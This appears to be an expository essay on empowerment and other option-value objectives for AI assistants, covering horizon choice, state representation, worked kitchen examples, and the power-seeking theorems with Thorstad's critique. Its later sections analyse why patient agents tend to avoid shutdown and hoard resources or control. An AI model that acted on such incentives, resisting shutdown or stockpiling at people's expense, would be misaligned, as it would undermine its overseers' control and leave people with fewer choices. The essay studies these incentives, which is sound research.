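# Choosing the horizon and the state representation when an AI assistant is told to preserve people's options

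## What is an option-value objective, and what must its designer choose?

An option-value objective is a rule that gives a high score to situations from which many different outcomes remain attainable, and a low score to those that lead to the same outcome whatever anyone does. Researchers have proposed such objectives for AI assistants because an assistant seldom knows for certain what the person it works for wants. The usual approach is to infer the person's goal from their behaviour. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can fail when people do not act as the assistant's model of them predicts, or when their real goal is missing from the assistant's list of candidates. The paper instead proposes an assistant that does not guess the goal. If heavy objects block a hallway, it clears a path so that the person can walk wherever they want.

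The idea of preserving options is older than its use in AI assistants. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a single measure of advantage that would fit a bacterium, a chimpanzee and a person with a bank account. They drew on the board game Othello, where players with more available moves do better on average, and their motto was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". The motto is hard to dispute, but it is incomplete as an instruction to a machine because the designer must also choose how far into the future an option may lie and when two options count as the same.

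### States, actions and discounting

Suppose an assistant helps a person run a kitchen. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including what is in the pantry, how much money is in the household account, and whether the oven works. Each time step is one day. At each step, the assistant and the person each take an *action*, such as ordering flour or baking. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and those actions. For example, flour ordered today might arrive by tomorrow with probability 0.9. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions, such as "order flour whenever less than a kilo is left".

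To compare policies, a designer assigns each state a number, its *reward*, and needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The standard method is a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With daily steps and a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in three days counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or about 7.3. A reward of 1 every day forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, the same as ten days without discounting. This is why 1/(1 − factor) is called the *effective horizon*, which is two steps at a factor of 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. The horizon is a rough guide rather than a cutoff, since a reward ten days away still has about 35 per cent of its weight at a factor of 0.9.

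In most applications, the designer writes the reward by hand (for example, supper is ready and the kitchen is not on fire). An option-value objective instead computes the reward from the transition probabilities, based on what could follow from each state. Du and colleagues combine the two by adding a weighted option score to an ordinary reward for things such as avoiding collisions.

### Empowerment

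The best-known option score is *empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues adapted from information theory. It is the most information, in bits, that a person could send through their actions alone to a recipient who sees only the state of the world some number of steps later.

Two quantities from information theory make this exact. The *entropy* H(S) is the uncertainty about a future state S before anyone observes it. The *mutual information* between actions A and that state is the amount by which knowledge of the actions reduces the uncertainty:

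I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A light switch that always works carries one bit about the lamp, provided the person flips a coin to decide its position. A switch wired to nothing, under a lamp that goes on and off at random, carries zero. The empowerment of a state s over n steps is then

Eₙ(s) = max I(A; Sₙ)

where A is a sequence of n actions that starts in s, Sₙ is the state n steps later, and the maximum runs over every way of choosing the sequence at random. (Klyubin and colleagues put the agent's sensor reading where this formula has the state, a detail that matters below.) The random choice is only a measuring device. Nobody expects the person to act that way, and Du and colleagues note that this distribution never generates any behaviour.

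In a deterministic world, where each action sequence leads to exactly one state, the formula shrinks to a count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a later introduction to the subject, derive this in a few lines. Once the actions are known, no uncertainty about the outcome remains, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). What is left to maximise is the entropy of the outcome. Entropy over N possible values is greatest when all N are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ N. The person can always bring that about: pick one action sequence for each reachable state and choose among those sequences with equal probability. So

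Eₙ(s) = log₂ (number of distinguishable states reachable in n steps)

Suppose a person has enough eggs for one omelette, enough flour for one loaf, and two steps before supper. In each step they can cook the eggs, bake the bread or do nothing, and repeating a dish changes nothing. That makes nine action sequences but only four end states (nothing, omelette, bread, both), so the empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit, whether from 2 to 4 or from 500 to 1,000. When the results of actions are partly random, counting end states is not enough, and one has to search for the maximum with an iterative algorithm.

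Empowerment in this sense measures what someone could do. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call it potential empowerment and distinguish it from *effective empowerment*, the information that a person's actions carry about future states under their actual behaviour. Someone who has bread for supper every night has no effective empowerment over supper, even if the pantry is full of other food. In Ji and colleagues' example of a hill, a policy that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the summit, from which many routes lead down, and stays there, while policies that maximise effective empowerment walk down the routes.

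Another option score, *reachability*, measures how surely and how soon one state can be reached from another. *Attainable utility* measures how well a given auxiliary goal could be achieved from a state. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) defines POWER as the best value attainable from a state, averaged over a distribution of possible reward functions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses *individual power*, which measures in bits how many goals from a specified family a person could attain, and how reliably. If a person can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining the chosen one, their individual power is log₂ k, the same formula as before with goals in place of states.

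### Two horizons

The n in the definition of empowerment is the *counting horizon*, which is how far ahead of a given state one looks when counting what a person could bring about. Changing it can greatly change the score. Salge and colleagues compute empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. With n = 1 there are at most five outcomes, and the middle of a tiny closed room, where the agent can take just one step in each direction before reaching a wall, scores the same as a cell in an open field. With n = 5 the scores range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits (11 to 46 reachable cells), and well-connected cells score higher. With n = 100 the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, and the score gives no reason to prefer one cell to another.

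All this concerns the score of a single state. An assistant passes through many states, and its designer must also say how the scores of those states combine. That is the *planning horizon*: how far ahead the assistant adds up the option scores of the states still to come. Ji and colleagues write the objective of an empowerment-maximising policy as a discounted sum, which in simplified notation is

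Eₙ(s₀) + γ Eₙ(s₁) + γ² Eₙ(s₂) + …

with s₀, s₁, s₂ for the successive states and γ for the discount factor. The counting horizon sits inside each term. The planning horizon determines how many terms carry weight.

The kitchen example shows why the counting horizon and the discount factor can't replace each other. If the counting horizon is one day and the discount factor is 0.99, the assistant tries to give the person a wide choice of things to do within each of the next hundred days or so. A chance to open a bakery next spring adds nothing to any day's count, because no one can open a bakery with a single day's actions. Now suppose the counting horizon is a year, but the objective gives weight only to the state that the assistant's next action produces. The bakery then counts, along with everything else the person could bring about in the year after that action, but the choices the person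 will have next month, counted from then, get no weight. An objective can therefore look far ahead in one respect and not in the other, so "a long horizon" alone is ambiguous.

Published objectives differ in how they set the counting horizon and the assistant's discount factor. Du and colleagues set the counting horizon by hand and keep it separate from the discount factor in the assistant's learning problem. Heitzig and Potham use two discount factors, one for how long the person takes to attain a goal and one for how the assistant weighs the person's power now against their power later. Ji and colleagues replace the fixed n with a random stopping time whose typical length depends on a discount factor, and they use the same factor to discount the sum over states, although the mathematics doesn't require the two to be equal. Using one factor is convenient for proving theorems, but a designer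 who raised it to make an assistant plan further ahead would also change which outcomes enter each score, perhaps without noticing.

Some work omits the planning horizon. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare several measures at one fixed state. They add in a footnote that an objective for a robot in real use would have to combine the scores of all the states the robot passes through, and that a policy may score differently as a result. Ranking states by such a measure is therefore not enough to rank plans.

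Turner and colleagues regard the counting horizon as a defect of empowerment. They object that the choice of n is arbitrary and ignores the agent's own discount rate. They also give an example of a small world in which one state's score depends on whether n is even or odd, so the score never settles as the horizon grows. A random stopping time of the kind Ji and colleagues use should reduce this second problem, since it spreads the score over many values of n. The first problem remains because someone still has to pick the factor that sets the stopping time.

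### Which differences count, and whose options

In the supper example, the state recorded which dishes are on the table at the end. If it records only whether there is anything to eat, the four outcomes become two, and 2 bits become 1. If it records the whole course of events, an omelette made early differs from one made late, and the nine action sequences produce seven distinguishable histories, or about 2.8 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole trajectories in this way, while the original definition uses the end state. The kitchen, the ingredients and the person's abilities are the same in all three cases. Only the *state representation* has changed, which is the set of features that decides which outcomes count as different.

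The designer must choose which outcomes count as different. For example, turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result to someone who looks only at which page lies open, but different results to someone who also registers the feeling of the moving hand. Klyubin and colleagues, who saw this problem from the start, counted outcomes as different if the agent's sensors can tell them apart. This removes the need for an outside judge, but the designer must still choose which sensor input to use. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that a designer can compute empowerment from a selected part of that input to focus it on particular aspects of the world.

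A drawing by Du and colleagues shows how the features combine with what a person can do. A robot operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, doors B and C lead to different places, and door D leads to the same place as C. The robot opens only B and C, because opening A or D would add nothing to the count. Door D adds nothing because the representation describes where the person ends up and leaves out the way they took, so it would miss it if the person liked the view from D.

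The designer must also choose whose options the objective counts. In the original work an agent scores its own, and POWER likewise measures what the acting agent could achieve. Du and colleagues score the person's options, as do Heitzig and Potham, who object that reachability and attainable utility, in their published forms, measure what is open to the agent and give little information about what the human can do. This choice matters wherever two parties share an environment. Salge and colleagues report simulations in which several agents each pursue their own empowerment. In some of these worlds all the agents end up with a good deal of empowerment, and in others one agent can gain only at another's expense. An assistant that scored its own options might therefore raise its score by reducing the person's, for example by keeping the only key to the pantry.

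To score a person's options, an assistant has to estimate what the person could do and which results the person would notice, whereas an agent scoring its own options can read its own sensors. Errors in the assistant's model of the person therefore carry over into the score.

### Three plans

A small example with invented numbers illustrates these choices. The kitchen assistant must commit to one of three plans. Under *Serve*, it keeps the pantry in ordinary use and spends its spare time on repairs, which it completes by step 5. Under *Spend down*, it makes all the stores and savings available to the person at once, and little is left afterwards. Under *Stockpile*, it locks everything away for four steps while it buys and builds, and the person has no choice about what to eat. From step 5 on, the person has a far better kitchen than before.

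The table gives the number of distinguishable outcomes the person, not the assistant, can choose among at each step. It also gives these numbers in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm, since the world is deterministic. Every count uses the same horizon and the same set of features.

| Plan | Outcomes at each of steps 1 to 4 | Outcomes at each step from 5 on | Bits at each of steps 1 to 4 | Bits at each step from 5 on |
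|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | 8 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Spend down | 16 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Stockpile | 1 | 64 | 0 | 6 |

A single outcome is worth 0 bits, since a person with one possible future has no choice. Spend down scores highest at each of the first four steps, Stockpile scores highest at every later step, and Serve comes second throughout. The plan with the highest total depends on how many steps the assistant adds up and how quickly it discounts them. The entries would change if the assistant used another counting horizon or a description of the kitchen that distinguished different states.

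## What does an assistant neglect when its horizon is short?

If the kitchen assistant judges its three plans by the person's options at a single step, it picks Spend down when it looks at step 1 and Stockpile when it looks at step 5. It never picks Serve, which comes second at every step. A plan like Serve can win only if the assistant adds up the scores from several steps.

### Where the choice changes

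One way to add them up is a discounted average. With a discount factor γ, the bits at step t get the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹. These weights sum to 1, so the result is in bits per step. Steps 1 to 4 together carry a weight of 1 − γ⁴, and everything from step 5 on carries γ⁴. Writing w for γ⁴, the scores are:

- Serve: 3(1 − w) + 4w = 3 + w
- Spend down: 4(1 − w) + w = 4 − 3w
- Stockpile: 0(1 − w) + 6w = 6w

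Serve beats Spend down when 3 + w exceeds 4 − 3w, so w must be above 1/4. This requires a discount factor above 0.707, or an effective horizon longer than about 3.4 steps. Serve beats Stockpile when 3 + w exceeds 6w, so w must be below 0.6. This requires a discount factor below 0.880, or an effective horizon shorter than about 8.3 steps. The assistant therefore picks Serve when its effective horizon is between about 3.4 and 8.3 steps.

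| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Serve | Spend down | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.06 | 3.81 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.24 | 3.28 | 1.44 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.41 | 2.77 | 2.46 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.66 | 2.03 | 3.94 |

At a discount factor of 0.7, the assistant narrowly prefers Spend down, which leaves the person with 2 outcomes to choose from from step 5 on, instead of the 16 that Serve would have given. Those later steps carry only about a quarter of the weight in the score. Steps from 15 on carry 0.7 per cent in total, so a plan that permanently removed 4 bits of choice from step 15 would lower the weighted average by only 0.03 bits. An extra tenth of a bit at the first step would make up for that loss.

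These thresholds also depend on how long a plan's effects take to arrive. If the early phase lasted forty steps instead of four, the assistant would pick Serve only at factors between about 0.966 and 0.987. That range does not overlap with the earlier one, so no single factor would lead the assistant to pick Serve in both cases. At a factor of 0.8, which works well in the table, it would pick Spend down in the slower kitchen.

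### What an n-step count leaves out

So far we have varied only the planning horizon and taken the counts as correct. A short counting horizon causes a different problem because it changes the counts in the table. Catenacci Volpi and Polani note in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* that empowerment captures only the effects of an agent's actions that occur within its horizon.

Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire have varied n in small simulated worlds. The agents in these worlds score their own options, not another person's, but the count works in the same way. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, starts with an endless empty grid on which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. In n steps the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, for n = 5. The paper then adds a box that the agent can push and whose position it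 can sense. Near the box, the five-step score rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can choose where the box ends up as well as where it stands. More than five cells from the box, the score is still 5.93 bits.

An agent seven cells from the box therefore has no reason to move towards it, because the neighbouring cells all score the same. An assistant that counts one day ahead likewise has no reason to favour steps towards the bakery.

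*Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) compared the box scores at n = 3, 5 and 7 with closeness centrality, a graph-theory measure that is high for states with short paths to all the others. Empowerment and centrality rose together wherever the box was within reach. Elsewhere, empowerment stayed constant while centrality kept changing. The agreement began sooner when n was larger. Anthony calls the failure to tell states apart at small n "blindness". The opposite failure, "boredom", makes every cell of the ten-by-ten maze score the same at n = 100.

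No single horizon n suited the whole of a 400,000-state network in which a few states had a great many links and most had few. At n = 2 the score failed to distinguish among the poorly connected states, and at n = 7 it failed to distinguish among the well-connected ones.

### Dead ends that count as options

Even with a larger n, an n-step count treats each state the agent can be in after n steps as one outcome, whatever can happen afterwards. Anthony points out that two states from which an agent can reach equally many others in three steps get the same score, even if every state within reach of one of them is a dead end. By this count, a person who can end the week with either a full pantry or an empty one has two outcomes, and the empty pantry counts as much as the full one. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example in which two states score the same for every n, although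 one gives the agent more control over its path through later states.

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, showed how this affects behaviour in a simplified game of Pac-Man. Three ghosts chase the player through a maze by the shortest route, but are penalised for following another ghost's path, so they tend to surround the player. The game has no points and no explicit goal. A caught player can no longer move, so its empowerment is zero. Yet a player that chose its moves by the ordinary n-step empowerment score did not try to avoid the ghosts, and raising n from 1 to 4 did not help it survive longer. The score counted being able to reach a cell where the ghosts would trap the player as much as being able to reach safety.

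### Soft-horizon empowerment

Anthony and colleagues' remedy, *soft-horizon empowerment*, adds a second horizon. The agent still chooses among sequences of n actions, but it judges each sequence by what would remain possible over a further m steps. They compare this to a board game player who works out a few moves exactly and has a hazier idea of what comes after.

1. List the sequences of n actions, keeping only one for each state that they can reach.
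2. Extend each sequence with every possible continuation of m actions, and work out where each combination ends.
3. Find the mix of full sequences, n + m actions long, that transmits the most information about the final state. In a deterministic world this mix makes all the final states equally likely.
4. For each n-step sequence a, average over its K possible continuations b, all with equal weight: p(s | a) = (1/K) Σ p(s | a, b). This gives a rough forecast of where the sequence could lead.
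5. Put sequences whose forecasts overlap into the same group. The designer sets the number of groups, and an algorithm called the information bottleneck does the sorting, merging sequences while keeping as much information as it can about the final states.
6. From each group, keep the sequence whose continuations together contribute the most information to the mix from step 3.

Suppose a person has a broken oven, and n and m are both one day. If they repair the oven today, they can have bread, a roast or a pie tomorrow. If they sell it, they can only have a cold supper. Ordinary one-step empowerment counts "oven repaired" and "oven sold" as one outcome each. The soft-horizon method counts four possible suppers, or 2 bits in all. Three of the four follow from the repair, so the repair contributes 1.5 bits and the sale 0.5, and an algorithm that may keep only one action keeps the repair.

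Borrowing a neighbour's oven would allow the same three hot suppers as repairing the broken one. The two actions lead to different states, but their futures overlap completely, so step 5 groups them together. Anthony and colleagues call this overlap *strategic affinity*. Their earlier method, which had no second horizon, reliably grouped two action sequences only if they led to the same state. Other groupings were arbitrary unless random disturbances happened to make neighbouring outcomes overlap.

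In the Pac-Man game, the player survived longer even with m = 1, and each further increase in m helped more. When there was a second horizon, a larger n generally helped too. The player often waited for a ghost to come up directly behind it when no others were near, because a ghost in that position moves predictably. The authors doubt that staying so close to danger would be desirable in every setting.

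They also tried the method on puzzles modelled on Sokoban, a box-pushing game. In one, three boxes sat in separate traps and the player had 14 steps, which allow 268 million action sequences but lead to only 229 different states. With m = 5 and four sequences to keep, the algorithm recovered the three boxes as fully as possible in 81, 43 and 69 per cent of runs respectively. The box with the lowest figure was the one the player could not push through its doorway within 14 steps.

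Even with a second horizon, the player neglects losses that appear only after both horizons have passed. In another test it started on top of a wall, from which it could drop into a room on either side but never climb back. With n and m both set to 2, it left the wall in all 1,000 runs, going east in 51.8 per cent of them and west in the rest. Staying put would have kept both rooms open. But a player can reach nine cells in two steps from either the wall or well inside a room, so the two-step count did not reflect that dropping down closed off the other side. When the researchers made movement in the eastern room unreliable, the player went west every time. It avoided the eastern room because the loss of control there showed up within four steps, but it still gave up that room permanently because the effect of doing so would have shown up only later.

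### Why researchers kept horizons short

The main reason for using short horizons was the amount of computation that longer ones require. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences of five steps and about 6.1 billion of fourteen. The problem is worse when time runs in small increments. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), a study of control problems in which states vary smoothly, reports that with simulation steps of 0.01, the number of actions needed to cover a useful stretch of time can make the computation impractical.

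Keeping one sequence per reachable state, as in step 1 above, makes the computation grow with the number of states instead. This helps a lot in a small maze, but less in a pantry where each of twenty items may be present or absent, which gives over a million states. The soft-horizon method's computation also still grows exponentially with m. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) avoids listing the sequences. One neural network proposes actions, another infers from the first and last states which actions were taken between them, and the success of the inference gives an estimate of empowerment.

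Making empowerment easier to compute does not settle which horizon to use. As Catenacci Volpi and Polani make explicit, the standard definition assumes that an agent fixes all n actions in advance and does not react to what happens along the way. This hardly matters over two steps, but over a hundred steps in an unpredictable world, the definition can badly understate what a person who adjusts could achieve. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026), which uses empowerment in a controller that repeatedly plans some steps ahead, found that the results were highly sensitive to the planning horizon and that longer horizons did not steadily improve them. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) replaces the single n with a discounted combination of many values, and claims that this removes the need to find the right horizon for each environment.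 This does remove the sharp cutoff, but the designer still has to choose a discount factor, as with Ji and colleagues' random stopping time.

### The case for a short horizon

In the three-plan example, a short planning horizon has the clear advantage of discouraging hoarding. The assistant never picks Stockpile when the discount factor is below 0.880, because the benefits arrive too late to make up for four steps without any choice. A longer horizon can make hoarding worthwhile because the assistant gives more weight to the far future.

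Another of the Sokoban tests suggests that a short counting horizon can have a similar effect. A box blocked a doorway, and the player had four steps to act. When Anthony and colleagues set the counting horizon, m, to 3 steps, the runs split almost evenly between pushing the box out of the way and pushing it into the doorway. With m = 5, the player usually left the box where it was and stood next to it, because 38 outcomes remained open from there, compared with 31 after clearing the door. Someone who wanted to walk through the door would have preferred the shorter horizon, because it led the player to clear the way in about half the runs.

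Short counts can also be good enough. In the ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to every other cell, so a local count gave a fair idea of the whole layout. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* reports that a short lookahead produced nearly the same behaviour as optimal control in a task with an explicit cost function. But its authors chose the horizon for each experiment informally, as the shortest that gave the effect they wanted. A designer can't tune the horizon that way for an assistant that is meant to work without knowing the person's goal. A maze is also much the same throughout, whereas Salge and colleagues warn that the world may change drastically just outside the horizon, in which case the local count is a poor guide to the rest.

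Anthony suggests starting with the smallest horizon n and raising it only if the agent finds nothing it can influence. This saves computation, but an agent that found something minor to influence nearby would stop raising n, even if something far more important was a few steps further ahead.

Discounting can stop an assistant from hoarding but leave the person with few options later. In the three-plan example, a discount factor below 0.707 makes the assistant choose Spend down over Stockpile, so the person gets four good days and then permanently has only two outcomes to choose from. Discounting also protects only against hoarding that takes a long time to provide more options. Suppose Stockpile locked the pantry for one step instead of four and offered its 64 outcomes from step 2 on. It would then score 6γ and beat both other plans at any factor above about 0.60, an effective horizon of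 only 2.5 steps. Below that value the assistant would pick Spend down, and no discount factor would make it pick Serve.

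## When does a long horizon lead the assistant to hoard resources or hold on to control?

At a discount factor above 0.880, the kitchen assistant locks the pantry for four steps so that the person can choose among 64 outcomes afterwards. It stockpiles for the person. Most theory about far-sighted machines concerns a different danger, in which a machine gathers resources or resists being switched off to serve its own goal.

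### POWER at short and long horizons

The exact definition of POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* starts with a reward function R, drawn at random from some distribution. If V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total of that reward that the agent could collect from state s, then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the random draws of R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average per step, so that the score stays finite as γ nears 1.

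Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With k states to choose from and stay in, a perfectly patient agent has a POWER of k/(k + 1).

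This score levels off much faster than a logarithm does. Going from 16 outcomes to 64 adds 2 bits of empowerment but only about 0.04 of POWER. If the designer scored the three kitchen plans by k/(k + 1) at each step, the assistant would pick Serve at effective horizons from about 2.7 to 38 steps, compared with 3.4 to 8.3 when the plans are scored in bits. How soon a longer horizon leads to stockpiling therefore depends partly on how much the score still rises with each added option when there are already many.

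The discount factor also affects which states have high POWER. When it is close to 0, only the next step matters, and a maze cell from which the agent can go to two other cells or stay put scores 3/4 wherever it is. Researchers who computed POWER for small grid mazes found that at a factor of 0.01, junctions scored highest, corridors next and dead ends lowest, regardless of where in the maze they were. At 0.99, the highest scores clustered around a few central cells, from which no goal was far away. An irregular grid of 220 cells showed the same shift. The researchers later put two agents on one grid and found that agents whose final goals did not conflict still tended to compete over which positions were valuable.

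The incentive to move towards the centre is weak, though. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of neighbouring maze cells can't differ by more than 0.01. A patient agent therefore has little to gain from a better position when it can undo its moves, but much more to lose from changes it can't undo, such as being switched off for good.

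### What Turner and colleagues proved

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right and cannot come back. The right branch offers everything the left one does and more. Some goals are attainable only on the left, even though going right looks better. Turner and colleagues show that such goals are never in the majority, in the following sense.

We can match each state on the left with a different state on the right, so that whatever the agent could do on the left, it could also do on the right with the matched states. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matched states makes right better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and no two have the same partner. So, ties aside, at least half of the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states favour going right, which is the sense of "most" reward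 functions in the paper.

The proof requires a relabelling of states that swaps some pairs and leaves every other state unchanged. At discount factors below 1, the matched branches must agree on which states the agent visits and when, which is hard to satisfy, according to the paper. The requirement is weaker at a factor of exactly 1, where only the long-run average of the reward matters and anything temporary has no effect. The relabelling then has to match only the states, or cycles of states, in which the agent could remain forever. The theorem for this case also requires that these states do not appear in any other lasting pattern that could be optimal for some reward function.

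Shutdown is the main application. A perfectly patient agent avoids shutdown under most reward functions because it usually has several states it could stay in while running, but only one once switched off. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raise the guaranteed share of reward functions under which the agent avoids shutdown from a half to three-quarters for one small example. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once.

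Suppose the kitchen assistant had a goal of its own and could remain in any outcome available from step 5 on. It would have 2 such outcomes after Spend down, 16 after Serve and 64 after Stockpile. If their rewards were independent draws from the same distribution, each of the 82 outcomes would be equally likely to be the best. A perfectly patient assistant would then choose Stockpile with probability 64/82, or 78 per cent. An assistant that looked only at the first step, where Spend down offers 16 outcomes, Serve 8 and Stockpile 1, would choose Stockpile with probability 1/25, or 4 per cent.

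This example assumes that stockpiling leads to more lasting states. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when the discount factor is near 1. They do not yet understand formally when one agent's pursuit of POWER reduces what others can do. Since POWER changes continuously with the discount factor, an action that leads to strictly more of it at 1 also does so at factors close enough to 1, but the paper leaves open whether the result about which actions are optimal also holds at those factors. Even at 1, the theorem covers only where agents end up, not how they get there, and the paper includes an example in which gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

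### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these results give little support to the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse: power might help with a wide range of goals, agents might therefore pursue it, and they might pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

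In the theorems, the reward function includes everything the agent cares about. If an agent objects to robbery, its reward function assigns a low reward to every state that follows a robbery, and its optimal policy takes this into account. The bank example is therefore not a counterexample to the proofs. It does raise the question of which reward functions real systems will have, which the theorems don't address.

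The power-seeking theorems count every reassignment of rewards equally, whereas a designer tries to pick a good one. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the correct moral values among these four acts make helping her the wrong choice, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to harm her. Turner and colleagues partly accept this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The majority result is a reason not to assume that a patient agent with an arbitrary goal will accept shutdown, but it does not show how likely a carefully designed agent is to resist.

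Thorstad's Dreamland example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. Thorstad sees a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is weak evidence of what it will do, and the argument about shutdown fails as well. If the agent would go in, designers have an easy way to neutralise it.

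The first half of the dilemma is convincing, because the result depends on the state representation. Splitting shutdown into a thousand states changes which choice most reward functions favor, although nothing about the machine needs to change except perhaps a counter that no one cares about. The second half is weaker, because what most reward functions favor doesn't predict what any particular agent will do. An agent whose reward lies outside Dreamland will stay out however large Dreamland is, so building a Dreamland would not be a reliable safeguard.

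Thorstad also objects that the theorems rely on reinforcement learning, which he considers too simple a model for an agent clever enough to overpower humanity. But the proofs cover any agent that behaves optimally, however it learns or reasons, as long as its reward depends only on the state and its world is finite and fully observable. Real systems may not meet these conditions. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that advanced trained systems would still tend to seek power under most reward settings, and Thorstad is right that this goes well beyond what they proved.

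An assistant with an option-value objective is easier to analyse because its designer knows the reward function and can examine what it favours at a long horizon, instead of asking what most reward functions favour. The designer has also made keeping options open the goal itself, so moral scruples restrain the assistant only if the objective includes them.

### Effective empowerment when the discount factor nears 1

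Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to maximise effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. For a single action, it is the mutual information

I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the state in which they take it, and s⁺ is the state K steps later. K is random and equals k with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, so its average is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The full objective is the expected discounted sum of these terms over time.

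The paper proves that, under two assumptions and for a sufficiently large γ,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (the person's average reward)

Here e is about 2.718, and β describes how reliably the person chooses actions that serve their goal. The average is over the goals the person might have. An assistant that raises the left-hand side therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward. This is weaker than maximising the reward, since another plan might have a lower guaranteed minimum but give the person a higher average reward.

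The first assumption is that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states, so the person is as likely to care about the exact position of the flour bin as about whether there is supper. Since the guarantee is an average over all such goals, it may not hold for a person with one particular goal. The second assumption is that the person and the assistant could behave in some way that gives every state a positive probability of being reached from the starting state. The person does not have to be able to get back afterwards.

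The theorem holds only for a large discount factor, so it matters how effective empowerment behaves as the factor nears 1. The calculation below starts from the definition and does not come from Myers and colleagues.

Suppose a person sets a lamp to on or off each day by tossing a coin. Today's choice determines the lamp's state tomorrow, and then a new choice overwrites it. With probability 1 − γ, s⁺ is tomorrow's state and reveals today's choice. Otherwise it is a later state and reveals nothing about that choice. The lamp in s⁺ therefore matches today's choice with probability 1 − γ/2, and s⁺ carries 1 − h(γ/2) bits of information about the choice, where h(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. By contrast, if the person tosses a coin to make a single irreversible choice between two houses, every later state reveals that choice.

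| Discount factor | One day's lamp choice (bits) | All lamp choices, discounted sum (bits) | One irreversible choice (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.377 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.0072 | 0.072 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.00007 | 0.0072 | 1 |

At a factor of 0.99, a lifetime of lamp choices counts for less than a hundredth of one irreversible choice. The reason is general. Take a world with finitely many states, in which the person and the assistant follow fixed policies that depend only on the current state. Suppose the difference between two actions' effects on the state probabilities k steps later is at most Cλᵏ, for some constant C and some λ below 1. Averaged over the random K, the difference is then at most

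(1 − γ)Cλ / (1 − γλ)

which goes to zero as γ nears 1, and the information goes to zero with it. Repeating the choice does not make up for this. For choices that keep recurring, the information in each one shrinks like (1 − γ)², while the number of steps that carry weight grows only like 1/(1 − γ).

As the discount factor approaches 1, the only information that remains is about which part of the world the person will end up in and never leave. Each action can only reduce the remaining uncertainty about this, so the total reduction over all actions cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of such parts. If there is only one, the total goes to zero, and so does the minimum in the theorem. In such a world, the discount factor has to be large enough for the theorem to apply, but the theorem guarantees less as the factor gets closer to 1.

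For the kitchen assistant, a daily choice among 64 suppers is worth 6 bits if one looks only at the next day, but about 0.004 bits at a factor of 0.99. Locking the pantry for four days or stocking it for everyday use would barely change this measure, so the assistant would concentrate on choices with permanent effects.
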